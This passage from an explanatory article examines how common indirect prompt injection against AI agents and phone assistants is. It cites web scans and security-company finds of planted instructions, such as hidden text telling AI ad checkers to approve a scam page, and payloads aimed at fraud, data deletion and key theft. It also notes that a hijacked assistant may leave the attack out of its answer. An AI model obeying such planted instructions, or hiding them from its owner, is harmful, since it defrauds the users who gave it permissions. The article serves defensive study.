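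Older copies of the pages give a rough check on growth. Khodayari and colleagues found 9,676 pages with injected instructions in Common Crawl. The Internet Archive had copies of 8,620 of them from a year earlier, and 5,672 of those copies already contained an injected instruction. The number of such pages therefore grew by at most 71% over the year, and by less if other sites removed theirs. This figure covers injected instructions of every kind, so the number of malicious ones could have grown faster.

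Google expects attacks to grow in both scale and sophistication "in the near future". It gives no number or date, but anyone could test the forecast about scale by repeating the search.

Security companies have found individual cases that look more serious. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found a scam page selling "military glasses" that contained hidden instructions for AI ad checkers to approve the page. It had 24 injection attempts, hidden in different ways, so its author had clearly put some work into it. Unit 42 says attackers are "actively" using prompt injection, but it knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack fooling a working ad checker.

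Two other campaigns targeted agents directly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler found one site that posed as software documentation to run a payment scam and another that impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both used tricks to rank high in search results, so an agent that searches the web is more likely to reach them than one that opens pages at random.

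Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that Forcepoint, another security company, collected ten malicious texts meant for agents. Their aims included fraud, deleting data and stealing the keys that programs use to access online services. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* says that neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint did see the same wording on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools. It may be right about its ten examples, but shared wording is weak evidence of organised crime in general, because website owners may be copying from each other. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all the instructions they collected, most of which were not malicious. One instruction to repeat a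 fixed phrase forever appeared on 1,018 sites.

All three companies sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit if customers are worried. The pages they found are real, but we can't tell from them how many people's assistants did anything harmful as a result.

### Why are there so few known attacks on phones?

Researchers have repeatedly shown that they can hijack phone assistants, but most known crimes involve other systems. Attackers may not be interested yet, or they may have easier methods. Makers may also repair flaws before attackers can use them, or attacks may succeed without anyone recognising them.

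Google's findings suggest that attackers still have little interest in prompt injection. In 2025, security researchers published working data-theft instructions that anyone could have copied, but Google saw no significant use of them on the web. Its scan should have picked up failed attempts on ordinary web pages too, because it counted attempts rather than successes.

Attackers may be avoiding prompt injection because ordinary fraud pays better. Google thinks that they used to consider indirect prompt injection exotic and difficult, and that AI systems often failed to carry out harmful actions even after an attacker had fooled them. This explanation fits the NCSC's assessment that AI was "highly likely" to mostly improve attackers' existing methods up to 2027, not create new ones. But attackers' incentives could change quickly, because assistants are becoming more capable and therefore more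 valuable as targets, and Google notes that attackers are using their own agents to reduce costs.

Quick repair explains less. Google fixed the notification flaw before SafeBreach published it, so criminals who read about the attack were too late to use it in that form. But this can't explain why criminals didn't find attacks of their own, since participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition kept finding new ones at a steady rate. Repair can also fail, as in the Cline case, where someone used a stolen key days after the makers had dealt with Khan's report.

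Hidden attacks are the hardest possibility to rule out. A hijacked assistant uses permissions its owner has given it and may leave the attack out of its answer. If money disappears, the owner may blame a phishing email or a leaked password. Suppose that *n* attacks have succeeded and that each had an independent probability *d* of becoming publicly known. The chance that we would have heard of none is

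(1 − *d*)ⁿ

If one in a hundred successful attacks becomes known, about 300 could have happened before the chance that none was known fell below 5%. If only one in a thousand does, about 3,000 could have happened. A campaign that hijacked a million phones would almost certainly have come to light, but a few hundred attacks by stalkers or spies might not have.

Mass attacks are most likely absent because criminals still earn more from other methods. The web scans support this, although they don't cover messages. There is too little public evidence to tell whether few attacks on selected people have been reported because attackers have little interest in them or because they are poorly detected.

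A maker could learn much more by counting attempts and successes separately. It could randomly sample the messages and invitations that assistants had read, look for injected instructions, and check whether each assistant then did something its owner hadn't asked for.

| What the maker finds | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Few injected instructions | attackers aren't interested or have cheaper methods |
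| Many, but assistants rarely obey them | defences and repairs work |
| Many, and assistants often obey them | attacks succeed without anyone noticing |

To tell whether attackers have little interest in prompt injection or have easier methods, researchers could track attempts before and after an assistant gains the ability to make payments. If attackers already know how to use prompt injection and are only waiting for a better reward, attempts should rise soon afterwards. If attempts rise just after a researcher publishes a flaw and fall after the repair, quick repair matters more than it now appears to.

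The sample would have to include messages that no filter had flagged, since searching only for known phrases would miss the best attacks. The maker would also need good records, and David C advises companies to log tool calls and, where possible, everything the model reads and writes. He expects attackers to need several tries, so failed tool calls could reveal an attack early. Such logs would contain people's private messages, which makes this advice harder to follow on a phone than in an office.

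Google is in a good position to study injected instructions in mail and messages because it runs both Gmail and Gemini. It has said it will examine injected instructions on social media separately, but a study of mail and messages would be a better guide to the risk for phones.
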